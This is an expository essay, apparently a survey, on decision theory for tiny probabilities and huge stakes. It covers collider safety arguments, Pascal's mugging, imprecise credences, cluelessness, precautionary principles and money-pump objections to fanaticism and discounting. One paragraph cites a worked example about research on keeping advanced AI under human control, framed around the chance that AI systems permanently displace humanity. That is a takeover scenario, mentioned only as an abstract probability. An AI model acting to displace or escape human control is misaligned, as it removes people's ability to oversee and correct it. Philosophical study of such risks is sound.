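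The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was stronger, because the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that black holes would be harmless. First, several theories imply that small black holes would evaporate at once. Second, any that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and only those that lost it would be dangerous. Third, even if black holes could survive and lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A flaw in one of these arguments need not affect the others. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

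Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought the safety case was incomplete. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths means that the probability of disaster must be below

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Even if the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% to meet the limit of 1,000, and they saw no good argument that it was. The limit was only an illustration. They called for more work on the missing probabilities, with help from people outside physics.

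Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No one is confident enough in a long chain of physics to justify that number as an overall credence. It is better read as the probability of disaster if everything in the argument is right, and the main uncertainty is whether the argument is right.

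### The chance of disaster if the argument fails

A very low probability can be reliable. Anyone can work out the odds of winning a lottery with millions of tickets, and the draws provide a check on them. There is no similar calculation or check for the chance of a disaster given that a safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what number to use.

We cannot choose a number like 1 in 1,000 just because it seems modest. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasons for doubting the mugger are flawed, and that if they are, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest. His credence that the mugger is honest then rises from 1 in 10¹⁶ to about 1 in a million, and he should hand over his wallet for a promise of two million happy days.

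Karnofsky criticises people who feel too unsure to give a claim a probability below one in a million, so use one in a million, and are then certain that a donation which might save 10⁵⁰ lives is worth 10⁴⁴ lives. He would hesitate to bet at million-to-one odds that there is no flying spaghetti monster behind his head, because he could lose so much money. His hesitation doesn't mean he thinks the chance that the monster is there is one in a million.

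If an argument turns out to be flawed, we should go back to what the rest of our evidence supports. In the mugger's case, that evidence gives his story very little support. Finding a mistake in Pascal's reasoning would not favour the mugger's story over the countless other strange stories that conflict with it.

The evidence about colliders is more specific. Physicists had proposed definite ways a collision might cause a disaster, some of which depended on properties of matter they did not fully understand. But most frightening hypotheses in physics have presumably been false, and cosmic rays still provide some evidence of safety even if one version of the argument fails. These considerations can help us choose a probability, but they don't determine exactly what it should be.

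Ord and colleagues use a similar comparison to answer the worry that their method would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Nobody has suggested how a falling pencil could destroy the world, so they consider the world just as likely to end if you hold on to the pencil. That reply depends on an exact balance, which is as hard to justify here as it was with the mugger. But it does identify a real difference, because people have proposed a mechanism by which a collider could destroy the world.

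Even with a mechanism, the remaining uncertainty can determine whether an action is acceptable. Suppose the safety case for the collider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is between one in a million and 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.65 and 6,500. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the experiment would be acceptable at the lower figure but not at the higher one.

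## Replacing the single probability

Many philosophers and economists think no single probability is warranted without frequencies or a well-tested model. When the evidence leaves a wide range for the chance that a collider would cause a disaster if its safety case were flawed, they think it is a mistake to pick a figure in the middle and calculate with it. In their view, we need either a different way to represent belief or a way to decide without probabilities.

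### Risk, uncertainty and a bag of toothpaste

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Hansson (2005) explains in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* that you face a risk when you know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty when you don't know the probabilities or know them too imprecisely. He adds a third category, great uncertainty, in which you may also not know what your options are, what they could lead to, which experts to trust or how to value the results.

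Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that even when an expert gives a precise probability, anyone who isn't fully convinced by it is still deciding under uncertainty.

John Maynard Keynes made a similar point about the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, writing that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) quotes him and argues against this view, but also gives one of the best examples in its favour. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to exploit, so 54% seems no better than 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

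Defenders of the view think that even a perfect reasoner with your evidence about the bag would have no reason to choose 54%. Weirich writes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection cannot make up for missing information.

### A committee in place of a number

An imprecise credence represents your belief with a set of probabilities. For the toothpaste, the set might contain every value from 10% to 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has precise credences and revises them in the usual way when evidence arrives. You hold an opinion firmly only if all the members share it.

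Holding a range of credences, such as 10% to 80%, differs from being unsure which number in the range is correct. If you could say how likely each number was to be correct, you could take a weighted average and return to a single credence. Defenders of ranges deny that the evidence supports any particular weights.

An experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that people treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. They would also rather bet that a marble is not red than that it is not blue. If r, b and y are their probabilities for the three colours, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires

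b + y > r + y

and therefore b > r, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices. A committee can fit them, because its members all put red at 1/3 but range from 0 to 2/3 for blue, and people may prefer bets with known odds.

Some experiments find this pattern less often than the early ones did. A rival explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the unknown part of the urn. It would be very reasonable to suspect a mugger, but that is a reason to lower a single credence rather than replace it.

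### Acting on a range

Suppose you can pay 1 unit to avert a loss of 10⁹ units, and the probability of the loss could be anywhere between 0 and 10⁻⁶. Paying is worthwhile if the probability is above 10⁻⁹, but the range includes values both above and below that. The expected gain from paying rather than refusing is between −1 and 999 units.

One well-known rule is to score each option by the lowest expected value any committee member gives it, and choose the option with the highest score. Another, the core of the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, permits any option that at least one member ranks best. The table applies both rules to the threatened loss and to a similar case where paying 1 buys a chance of gaining 10⁹.

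| | Expected value of paying | Expected value of refusing | Worst-case rule | Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened loss of 10⁹ | −1 | −1,000 to 0 | Pay | Either |
| Promised gain of 10⁹ | −1 to 999 | 0 | Refuse | Either |

Under the worst-case rule, you pay when threatened and refuse when promised a reward, although the expected gain from paying has the same range in both rows. The worst case for a threat is that the danger is as probable as your range allows, so Yudkowsky's mugger can take everything you have by threatening to kill enough people. The worst case for a promise is that it is empty, so Bostrom's mugger, who promises happy days, gets nothing from you if your range starts at zero.

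In these examples, Levi's rule allows you to pay but never requires it. A third rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other single option is better according to every member. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares these rules and several others. Maximality and Levi's rule usually agree when there are two options, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose a coin's bias is completely unknown, and you can choose between $10 if it lands heads, $10 if it lands tails, and $4 for certain. Whatever the bias, one of the bets is worth at least $5, so the $4 is never best and Levi's rule excludes it. Maximality allows it, since neither bet is worth more than $4 for every possible bias. The worst-case rule requires it, because each bet might be worth nothing.

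### Zero, almost zero and no probability at all

The lower end of the range determines whether a mugger can eventually force you to pay. Suppose your credence in his promise stays between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁶ however much he promises. If he offers 10²¹ units, paying 1 has an expected gain of at least 9 for every probability in the range, so all three rules require you to pay. A range that includes zero prevents this, because refusing is always best if the probability is zero.

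Hájek and Jackson describe a similar argument against Pascal's wager. Hájek argued in 2000 that the wager fails if we may have an imprecise credence in God whose range includes zero. Duncan replies in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* that such a credence is a form of dogmatism. Bayes' rule supports this complaint. Suppose your range for the mugger's story runs from 0 to 10⁻⁶, and then you see something a million times more likely if the story is true than if it is false. The top of the range rises to about 50%, but the bottom stays at zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero under Bayes' rule. If the range had started at 10⁻⁹, the bottom would have risen to about 0.1%.

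A person whose probability range runs from 0 to 1 will still have that range after seeing evidence of this kind. The statistician Peter Walley considered this acceptable for someone who is completely ignorant, and pointed out that slightly narrower ranges do allow learning. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes instead that nobody should ever have the full range.

The case against assigning zero probability is strong even when a claim may be impossible. Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, yet Hájek and Jackson think that we, with our limited minds, should not give it a credence of 0 or 1. It would be odd to be more certain that someone's claim to operate the Seventh Dimension is false.

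No member of the committee has to assign zero probability to the mugger's promise if at least one member's credence in it falls faster than the promised payoff grows, as it would for someone who combined the leverage and complexity penalties. Levi's rule then permits you to refuse every offer. You only have to show that your evidence does not exclude the penalties, not that they are correct. But this member's credence may stay too low to justify paying even after strong evidence for the mugger's claim, such as the sky opening, in which case the rule would still permit you to refuse.

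Some authors propose an infinitesimal credence, which is above zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Wenmackers introduces the idea in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* with a dart that must hit some point on a line. If every point has an equal chance, that chance can't be a positive ordinary number, because infinitely many of them would add up to more than 1. But zero seems wrong too, because the dart might hit any point.

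An infinitesimal credence in the mugger's promise would justify refusing any finite reward, because multiplying an infinitesimal by a finite payoff gives another infinitesimal. If the reward is infinite, the result depends on how large the infinity is compared with the infinitesimal. It is doubtful that a person can hold such a credence. It also shares the main defect of a zero credence, since even evidence that favours the mugger by a googolplex to one leaves the probability infinitesimal.

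One can also say that the stranger's story has no probability, not even an imprecise one. Hájek and Jackson call this a probability gap. A payoff can't be multiplied by a missing probability, so the expected value of paying is undefined. It doesn't follow that you should refuse, because an undefined value is neither larger nor smaller than the value of your wallet. Similarly, if a random person in a stadium might reward or punish you enormously for what you do next, and that possibility has no probability either, then the expected value of everything you could do is undefined. You would need grounds for leaving such possibilities out in order to make any choice at all.

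### Arguing from possibilities

Hansson proposes grounds for judging what he calls mere possibility arguments, which go from "A can lead to B" to a conclusion about whether to do A. His subject is nanotechnology, where people argued about self-replicating machines and cures for major diseases long before anyone knew whether either was feasible.

The mere possibility of disaster can be a good reason not to do something. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. A companion tells him not to, because it could be loaded. Hansson thinks the visitor should listen, even with no reason to believe that it is. But we can make a similar argument against almost any act, since it could set off a chain of events that ends in war. Hansson therefore suggests two tests.

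In the test of alternative effects, we look for an opposite result of the same action that is no less plausible and at least as important. For example, insect-sized flying robots might be used for military attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that helps to prevent a war. In the test of alternative causes, we check whether a comparable result is just as plausible without the action. Critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful technology might do that, so the fear is not a reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

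The mugger's promise arguably fails both tests. He might punish you for paying, and some other powerful being might reward you for keeping your wallet. This argument resembles the reply that such possibilities cancel out, but here they need not balance exactly, because nothing is multiplied by the number of lives at stake. Hansson's version requires only that we cannot tell which of the two possibilities is more plausible.

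The tests still require us to judge what is "not less plausible", and Hansson is aware that this could bring probability in "through the backdoor". He answers that the clause only stops people from arguing from mere possibilities when they have better information. This works when we know nothing that favours either side. But someone who thinks a promise is slight evidence of its fulfilment does distinguish between the mugger's reward and his punishment. We then have to decide how large a difference in plausibility matters, which is much like choosing a threshold for probabilities. The pistol example also seems to depend on probability, because people have died after wrongly thinking a gun was unloaded, and leaving the trigger alone has no downside.

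Hansson has suggested other signs that a possibility is serious, including novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems in balance. These fit worries about a new technology quite well. But they cannot rule out a mugger's claim, because he can simply say that the effects will be novel and unlimited.

Precautionary principles give possibilities a formal role in policy. Governments adopted one of the first international versions at a 1987 conference on the North Sea, to cover the most dangerous substances entering the water. Such principles have three parts: a kind of damage, a standard of evidence that the damage might occur, and a remedy, such as a ban or further research. The standard of evidence is crucial, because a principle that accepts bare possibility can require contradictory actions. It would require you to pay Yudkowsky's mugger, because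 he might kill his simulated people if you refuse, and also not to pay him, because he might kill them if you do.

In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues defend the principle against complaints including that it is ill-defined and absolutist. They reply that it is no vaguer than other decision-making principles and that practice can make it more precise. This defence is reasonable for chemical regulation, where regulators can ask for a plausible mechanism or early signs of harm. It also means that a workable principle excludes some possibilities for lack of evidence, so someone has to decide how much is enough.

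### Cluelessness and unawareness

The same ignorance may affect ordinary choices. Most consequences of any act are unpredictable, so a person who cares about all of them seems to have little idea which acts are best. Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes a simple form of this problem from a complex one. Holding a door open might change who is born centuries from now, but you have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. In simple cases like this, Greaves thinks we may treat the unknown effects as balanced and base our decision on the effects we can foresee.

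In complex cases, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, so we cannot assume that the two sides balance. For example, saving children from malaria may affect population size, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good for later generations and that it would be bad. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem more widespread than Greaves believes.

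The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has applied the maximality rule to such choices. If some members of your committee think the long-term effects favour one charity and others think they favour another, the rule lets you choose either.

More recent work starts from possibilities that have never occurred to us. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds a catch-all to the hypotheses we know about, to cover every possible world they leave out. Even the known hypotheses are vague. If a hypothesis has one version worth 10 and another worth −10, a committee member who gives the good version 80% of the weight values the hypothesis at 6. Another who gives it 20% values the hypothesis at −6, and our evidence may not favour either weighting.

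DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the possibilities in the catch-all balance out, because the ones we have thought of are a biased sample. People notice ideas that interest them or make their own plans look good. Discovering a new danger in a plan should also change what we expect from undiscovered dangers, but it is unclear by how much.

His worked example is research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. He assumes it could change the probability that such systems permanently displace humanity by anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points. The probability could rise because the research might make companies complacent. He made up these figures, as he acknowledges, because he thinks there is no basis for a narrower range. The research is better than doing nothing on some assumptions and worse on others, so he concludes that we cannot rank the two by their total consequences.

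Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill disagree. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable committee has a member who thinks work on risks from AI saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. The dispute is about how wide the range should be, and people who accept imprecise credences can take either side.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues from three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, you need some reason to think that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred act a higher expected value. Second, you have no such reason if your understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding of the consequences for the whole cosmos is that coarse. The paper concludes that we are never justified in preferring any act to another because its total consequences are better.

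For someone facing a mugger, this removes the impartial argument for paying, but it also removes the impartial argument for buying bednets instead. DiGiovanni answers that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. These values give us plenty of reasons to help people, but a donor can't use them to work out which gift does the most good. The philosopher Jon Williamson makes the related complaint that imprecise credences in general lead to paralysis. Defenders reply, fairly, that some options really are incomparable and that a theory of belief should be able to represent this, though the donor still has to choose.

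Another objection is that we are unaware of many things in everyday decisions too, and nobody thinks we are clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday matters we understand the relevant mechanisms or have a record of success, so how we fill in the missing details rarely changes the verdict. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, models unawareness as a lack of time to work out the implications of what we already know. On that model, we can estimate how much we are missing and keep thinking until the remainder is unlikely to matter. This approach seems more promising for overlooked implications than for facts we have no access to.

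A competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that first prize went to Elliott Thornley for an essay about what happens when we add options or mix existing ones. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, decided not to award a separate prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry.

### Turning down a sure five dollars

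Elga's objection applies to anyone with an imprecise credence, however narrow the range. Suppose your credence in H, the claim that it will rain tomorrow, runs from 10% to 80%. You know that you will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that your opinion about H won't change in between.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

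Taking both bets guarantees you $5. But the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so Levi's rule allows you to refuse each bet when it is offered. You would then have nothing, although you knew from the start that taking both was better. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person could refuse both, and concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences.

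The same thing can happen with tiny probabilities. Suppose you give a strange claim a credence between 0 and 10⁻⁶. One person offers you 10⁹ if the claim is true, in exchange for 1 now. Another offers you 2 now if you agree to pay 10⁹ if it is true. Accepting both earns you 1 for certain, but you may refuse both. In practice, this would cost you little, because hardly anyone offers to take the other side of a mugger's promise. But Elga's claim is about ideal rationality, so the rarity of such offers doesn't answer it.

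He considers several ways to avoid the problem. You could always bet according to the midpoint of your range, which is 45% here. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you, but if your evidence can't support a precise credence, it is hard to see how it could support a precise price. You could instead narrow your range whenever you act, so that refusing A leaves you confident enough in H to accept B. But then your choice would change your confidence in H without giving you any evidence about H, as if putting on a raincoat were a reason to expect rain.

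A third possibility is to plan ahead, as Tarsney requires of people who leave long shots unranked. Someone who refuses A must intend to accept B. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same possible results for her whether she refused A earlier or was never offered it, so he sees no reason why she should be free to refuse B in one case and not the other.

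Elga originally thought that the worst-case rule failed as well, but he withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows the rule can foresee what she will do about B after each choice about A. If she accepts A, she will accept B too, because a sure $5 is better than a bet that might be worth −$5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B and end up with nothing. So she accepts both.

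The rule has a different drawback. It can make people pay to avoid information, as an example by the philosopher Roger White shows. A friend writes a sentence on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You have no idea whether the sentence is true, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 1. The friend paints over the markings that show which side is heads and tosses the coin. Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2. If you see the sentence facing up, the coin has landed heads if and only if the sentence is true, so your credence in heads now runs from 0 to 1. Seeing the denial has the same effect.

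Suppose you are also offered a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before looking, you value it at $2.50. After looking, its worst expected value is −$10, so you will refuse it. Under the worst-case rule, you should therefore pay up to $2.50 to avoid looking.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend the more permissive rules and argue that refusing both of Elga's bets can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Such arguments assume that what you should choose now depends only on what lies ahead, and never on the offers you have already turned down. DiGiovanni, whose conclusion depends on options being incomparable, rejects this assumption, which Sally's case also relies on. Without it, refusing A can give Sally a reason to accept B that she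 would not otherwise have had, even though she cares only about money.

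## Which principles of consistent choice to give up

Elga tests imprecise credences by asking what a person who has them might do with a pair of bets. Philosophers similarly test fanaticism and its rivals against principles that seem obvious individually but conflict with each other. Each main view gives up at least one of the principles in the table below.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
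|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. | If saving ten people is better than saving five, and saving five is better than saving one, then saving ten is better than saving one. |
| Stochastic dominance | An option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. | A 60% chance of saving ten people is better than a 50% chance. |
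| Separability | Parts of the world that neither option affects make no difference, even if you are unsure what they contain. | Uncertainty about life in another galaxy does not change which charity is better. |
| Background Independence | The same holds when you know exactly what those parts contain. | Learning that a million Egyptians lived happily does not change which charity is better. |
| Sure-thing principle | If two options are equally good unless some event happens, only their results in that event matter. | Two bets that pay the same on tails should be compared by what they pay on heads. |
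| Reflection | If you would not prefer A to B whatever answer you got to some question, you should not prefer A to B now. | If you would not prefer the train whoever won the election, you should not prefer it before the result. |
| Compensation | A large enough gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. | Enough happy lives on a distant planet can make up for fewer on Earth. |

Almost everyone in the debate keeps transitivity. The usual argument for it is the simplest money pump. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge you a cent for each swap until you are back with the option you started with. Still, Beckstead and Thomas think that taking the rejection of transitivity more seriously would be a fair reaction to their paradox.

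### Two coins and a distant galaxy

According to the Egyptology argument, critics of fanaticism must let remote events settle their choices. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) replies that fanatics must do this too. If outcomes are better the more happy lives they contain, wherever those lives are, nobody can keep both stochastic dominance and separability once gambles may have infinitely many possible prizes. Russell's proof adapts a result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which Goodsell had already applied to population ethics.

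Wilkinson gives a shorter version. It uses a St Petersburg game whose prizes are happy lives instead of dollars.

1. Toss an extra coin. With option H, you play the game if the coin lands heads and create nobody if it lands tails. Option T is the reverse.
2. Both options give a 1/2 chance of nobody, a 1/4 chance of two lives, a 1/8 chance of four and so on. By stochastic dominance, they are equally good.
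3. Now suppose that the same coins also determine how many people live in a distant galaxy, which you cannot affect. It will contain exactly as many happy lives as option H would create. By separability, H and T are still equally good.
4. If you choose H, both places get people or neither does. If you choose T, exactly one of them does.

| Total happy lives | Chance if you choose H | Chance if you choose T |
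|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The two columns match from four lives upwards, but T gives a 1/2 chance of two lives, while H gives a 1/2 chance of none. T is therefore better by stochastic dominance, which contradicts step 3.

The proof depends on the game having no largest prize. If the game stopped after ten flips, H would have a small chance of doubling the top prize, which T could never match, so T would no longer dominate.

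The proof assumes neither fanaticism nor expected value, so it applies to every view that accepts stochastic dominance and counts lives equally wherever they are. Fanatics can adopt a weaker principle that covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports an argument for fanaticism. But Russell asks what could justify this weaker principle. The idea that distant galaxies are irrelevant supports the full principle, which the proof rules out.

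### Preferring what you have not yet seen

According to the Indology argument, critics of fanaticism violate reflection, because they prefer a gamble that they know they would not prefer after the excavation. But Russell proves that stochastic dominance and reflection together imply that fanaticism is false, so fanatics who accept stochastic dominance must violate reflection too.

Suppose two St Petersburg games use separate coins, and every dollar matters equally. Minus pays $2, $4, $8 and so on, while Plus pays a dollar more at each step, so $3, $5, $9 and so on. Plus is better by stochastic dominance. But if a fanatic learns what Plus will pay before Minus is played, they will prefer Minus whatever the amount, because Minus is better than any finite sum. The fanatic therefore prefers Plus now, despite knowing that they would prefer Minus after learning what Plus will pay.

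In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett (2024) follows Russell and Isaacs in turning this into a money pump. You start with Minus and pay 50 cents to swap it for Plus. You then learn from the coin that Plus pays $17. You give up the $17 and pay another $1,000 to get Minus back. You now have the game you started with, but you are $1,000.50 poorer. You would have paid a million dollars for the second swap if the seller had asked. Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a similar series of offers exploits people who foresee their later choices.

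Fanatics can't avoid this problem by giving up expected value, because Beckstead and Thomas construct a game of this kind from fanaticism alone. For any payoff x₀, fanaticism implies that there is some x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, some x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A single game can combine these chances, with a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂ and so on. The game is at least as good as its 1/4 chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁ for certain. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the game is better than every prize it can give.

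Russell thinks the problem matters even if nobody ever runs such a game, because there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like, some of them extremely good or extremely bad.

Reflection also conflicts with stochastic dominance for people who leave some options unranked. Suppose you have no preference between a hike and a show, even if the hike comes with a free sticker. The first option gives you the hike and sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. The second gives you the show on heads and the hike alone on tails. Once you know how the coin landed, you will not prefer the first option, so by reflection you should not prefer it now. But stochastic dominance favours the first option, because both give an even chance of the hike or the show and only the first can include the sticker.

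### Any chance of infinity

Fanaticism is a thesis about finite prizes, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that it leads to what they call infinity obsession, the view that any positive probability of an infinite prize, however small, outweighs any finite good. Suppose you can have a billion-year utopia for certain. If fanaticism is true, a one-in-a-googol chance of some longer but still finite utopia is better. An endless utopia is better than that longer one, so the same chance of an endless utopia is also better than the certain billion years.

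Adding a version of the sure-thing principle makes matters worse, because any increase in the chance of the infinite prize, however slight, is then worth any sacrifice of finite goods. Barrett points out that we can't be certain our actions have no effect on such chances, and that it would be suspiciously convenient if the effects always cancelled out.

The practical consequences may be less drastic than this suggests. If infinite value is possible at all, a flourishing civilization is probably more likely to achieve it than a failing one, so we might have to do much the same things either way. But Beckstead and Thomas note that our reasons would change. The main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

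They also imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. These people can build a utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will spend nearly everything on the search, even as they become more certain that it will fail.

A ceiling on value keeps a tiny chance of an infinite prize from outweighing every finite good, provided that the ceiling applies to infinite prizes too. Discounting small probabilities does so only when the chance is below the threshold. Without a ceiling, a discounter would still give up any finite good for a chance just above the threshold.

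### Wilkinson's narrower principle

Wilkinson accepts Russell's proofs but thinks a version of the Egyptology argument still works. In the proof with H and T, what happens in the distant galaxy depends on the same coin as the outcome of your choice. Wilkinson therefore limits separability to backgrounds that are independent of both options, meaning that learning how the background turned out wouldn't change the probabilities of either option's outcomes. This limit blocks the proof but still allows the argument for fanaticism that uses independent uncertainty about Egypt.

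Tarsney showed that, with suitable independent background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value is stochastically dominant. Anyone who accepts both the restricted principle and stochastic dominance must therefore agree with nearly all the verdicts of expected value, including its neutrality about ordinary risks. So they cannot defend the restriction by saying that adding H to H is riskier than adding H to T, because that defence appeals to a dislike of risk.

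Wilkinson offers two better reasons. One is that transitivity and stochastic dominance are more plausible than separability, so we should keep only as much separability as is consistent with them. The other is a weaker form of the sure-thing principle. Suppose each possible answer to a question would leave you with the same two options but add some fixed amount to all their outcomes. If you would prefer the first option after every answer, you should prefer it now. This principle applies to uncertainty about Egypt, where each possible discovery adds a constant to both sides, but not to Plus and Minus, because learning the result of Plus turns a gamble into a fixed sum.

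This principle is reasonable in its own right, because adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the differences between them unchanged. But people who believe in a ceiling already deny that only those differences matter.

Barrett objects that restricting separability to independent backgrounds also removes much of its appeal. Facts about human nature or fundamental physics might have affected both how well the ancient Egyptians lived and how well your project will go. If so, the two are not independent, and fanatics may again have to learn about ancient Egypt before deciding. This doesn't refute Wilkinson's argument, which relies on the principle only where the background is independent. But it makes rejecting the principle less embarrassing, because accepting it doesn't guarantee that you can ignore ancient Egypt.

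### Paying to return to the same box

Discounters are also vulnerable to money pumps, and theirs require only a few possible prizes. Kosonen considers one of them a difficult challenge for discounting. It exploits violations of Independence, the principle that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, all else equal. The discounter in the earlier case who adds a coin toss that might lose a million dollars violates Independence.

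The following sequence adapts an example from Barrett. There are two boxes, and you ignore the best 6% and worst 6% of outcomes (an unrealistically high threshold). There is a 10% chance that the boxes are winners (the first two columns of the table).

| Probability | 5% | 5% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

You begin with the Risky box, and someone offers you the Safe box in exchange for it and $5. After you cut off both tails, Risky is worth $20 and Safe is worth

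(0.84 × $10 + 0.04 × $1,000) ÷ 0.88 = $55

so you pay. You then learn whether the boxes are winners. If they are not, Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10. If they are, Risky gives you an even chance of a million dollars, which is far too probable to ignore, while Safe contains $1,000. Either way, you now prefer Risky and pay another $5 to get it back. You have lost $10 for certain.

If you had looked ahead, you would have kept Risky from the start. But in a slightly different case, you lose money even if you look ahead. Suppose you can buy Safe now for $5, or wait to learn whether the boxes are winners and then take either one for free. You foresee that if you wait, you will choose Risky, which you currently value at only $20. So you pay $5 for Safe, which you could have had for free.

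Another money pump works against people who discount tiny chances of making a difference, rather than tiny chances of extreme outcomes. Suppose such a person ignores chances below 6% and is sure to receive $1,000,000. She pays a little to swap this for a 95% chance of the million plus a certain $50, because she ignores the 5% chance that the swap will lose her the million. For the same reason, she then pays to swap that for a 90% chance of the million plus a certain $100. Going back to the original million would now raise her chance of getting it by ten percentage points, which is above her threshold, so she pays to have it back.

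One general reply is to adopt a plan and stick to it, even if you would later prefer to change course. A resolute discounter who buys the Safe box keeps it whatever she learns. The same policy protects a fanatic who has swapped Minus for Plus, so it doesn't favour either side. But it requires people to act against their preferences at the time of choice, which many decision theorists consider irrational.

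### What a ceiling costs

People who maximize expected utility avoid these money pumps if their utility function has a ceiling and a floor. They also satisfy stochastic dominance, the sure-thing principle and reflection. However, they have difficulty with known backgrounds. For example, someone whose utility function flattens as more lives are saved has to decide whether to count lives that doctors saved long ago.

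Russell describes a function that seems to avoid the problem. Let the utility of n happy lives be

U(n) = −2⁻ⁿ

This utility function rises from −1 towards an upper bound of 0. Adding a known number of lives, a, to every outcome multiplies all expected utilities by 2⁻ᵃ, so the ranking of the options never changes.

This utility function avoids fanaticism about happy lives but leads to fanaticism about unhappy ones. If negative numbers represent unhappy lives, and known backgrounds are still to make no difference, the curve must keep its shape below zero. One unhappy life then has a utility of −2, ten have −1,024 and twenty have about −1,000,000. Someone with this function would not give up one certain happy life for a 49% chance of any number of happy lives, but she would accept one certain unhappy life to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of twenty.

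Russell proves that this is unavoidable under fairly weak assumptions. If you keep stochastic dominance, the sure-thing principle, Background Independence and Compensation (for losses as well as gains), you must be fanatical about good outcomes or about bad ones. The proof also assumes that you can rank an even chance of a good and a bad outcome against getting neither. People who leave many gambles unranked, as Tarsney allows, can reject that assumption.

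The other option is to give up Compensation by setting a separate ceiling for each part of the universe and adding up the results, which preserves full separability. Suppose n lives in a galaxy are worth n/(n + k), where k is a trillion. Two trillion people in one galaxy are then worth about 0.67, but the same people divided equally between two galaxies are worth 1. Moving half of them would make the world 50% better even if nobody's life changed. Most people who care about welfare find that harder to believe than a ceiling on the total.

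### Barrett's case for moderation

Barrett argues that these results leave fanaticism without support. He thinks fanaticism is so implausible that only a very strong argument could justify it, and that accusing people who reject it of inconsistency is not strong enough if fanatics are inconsistent too.

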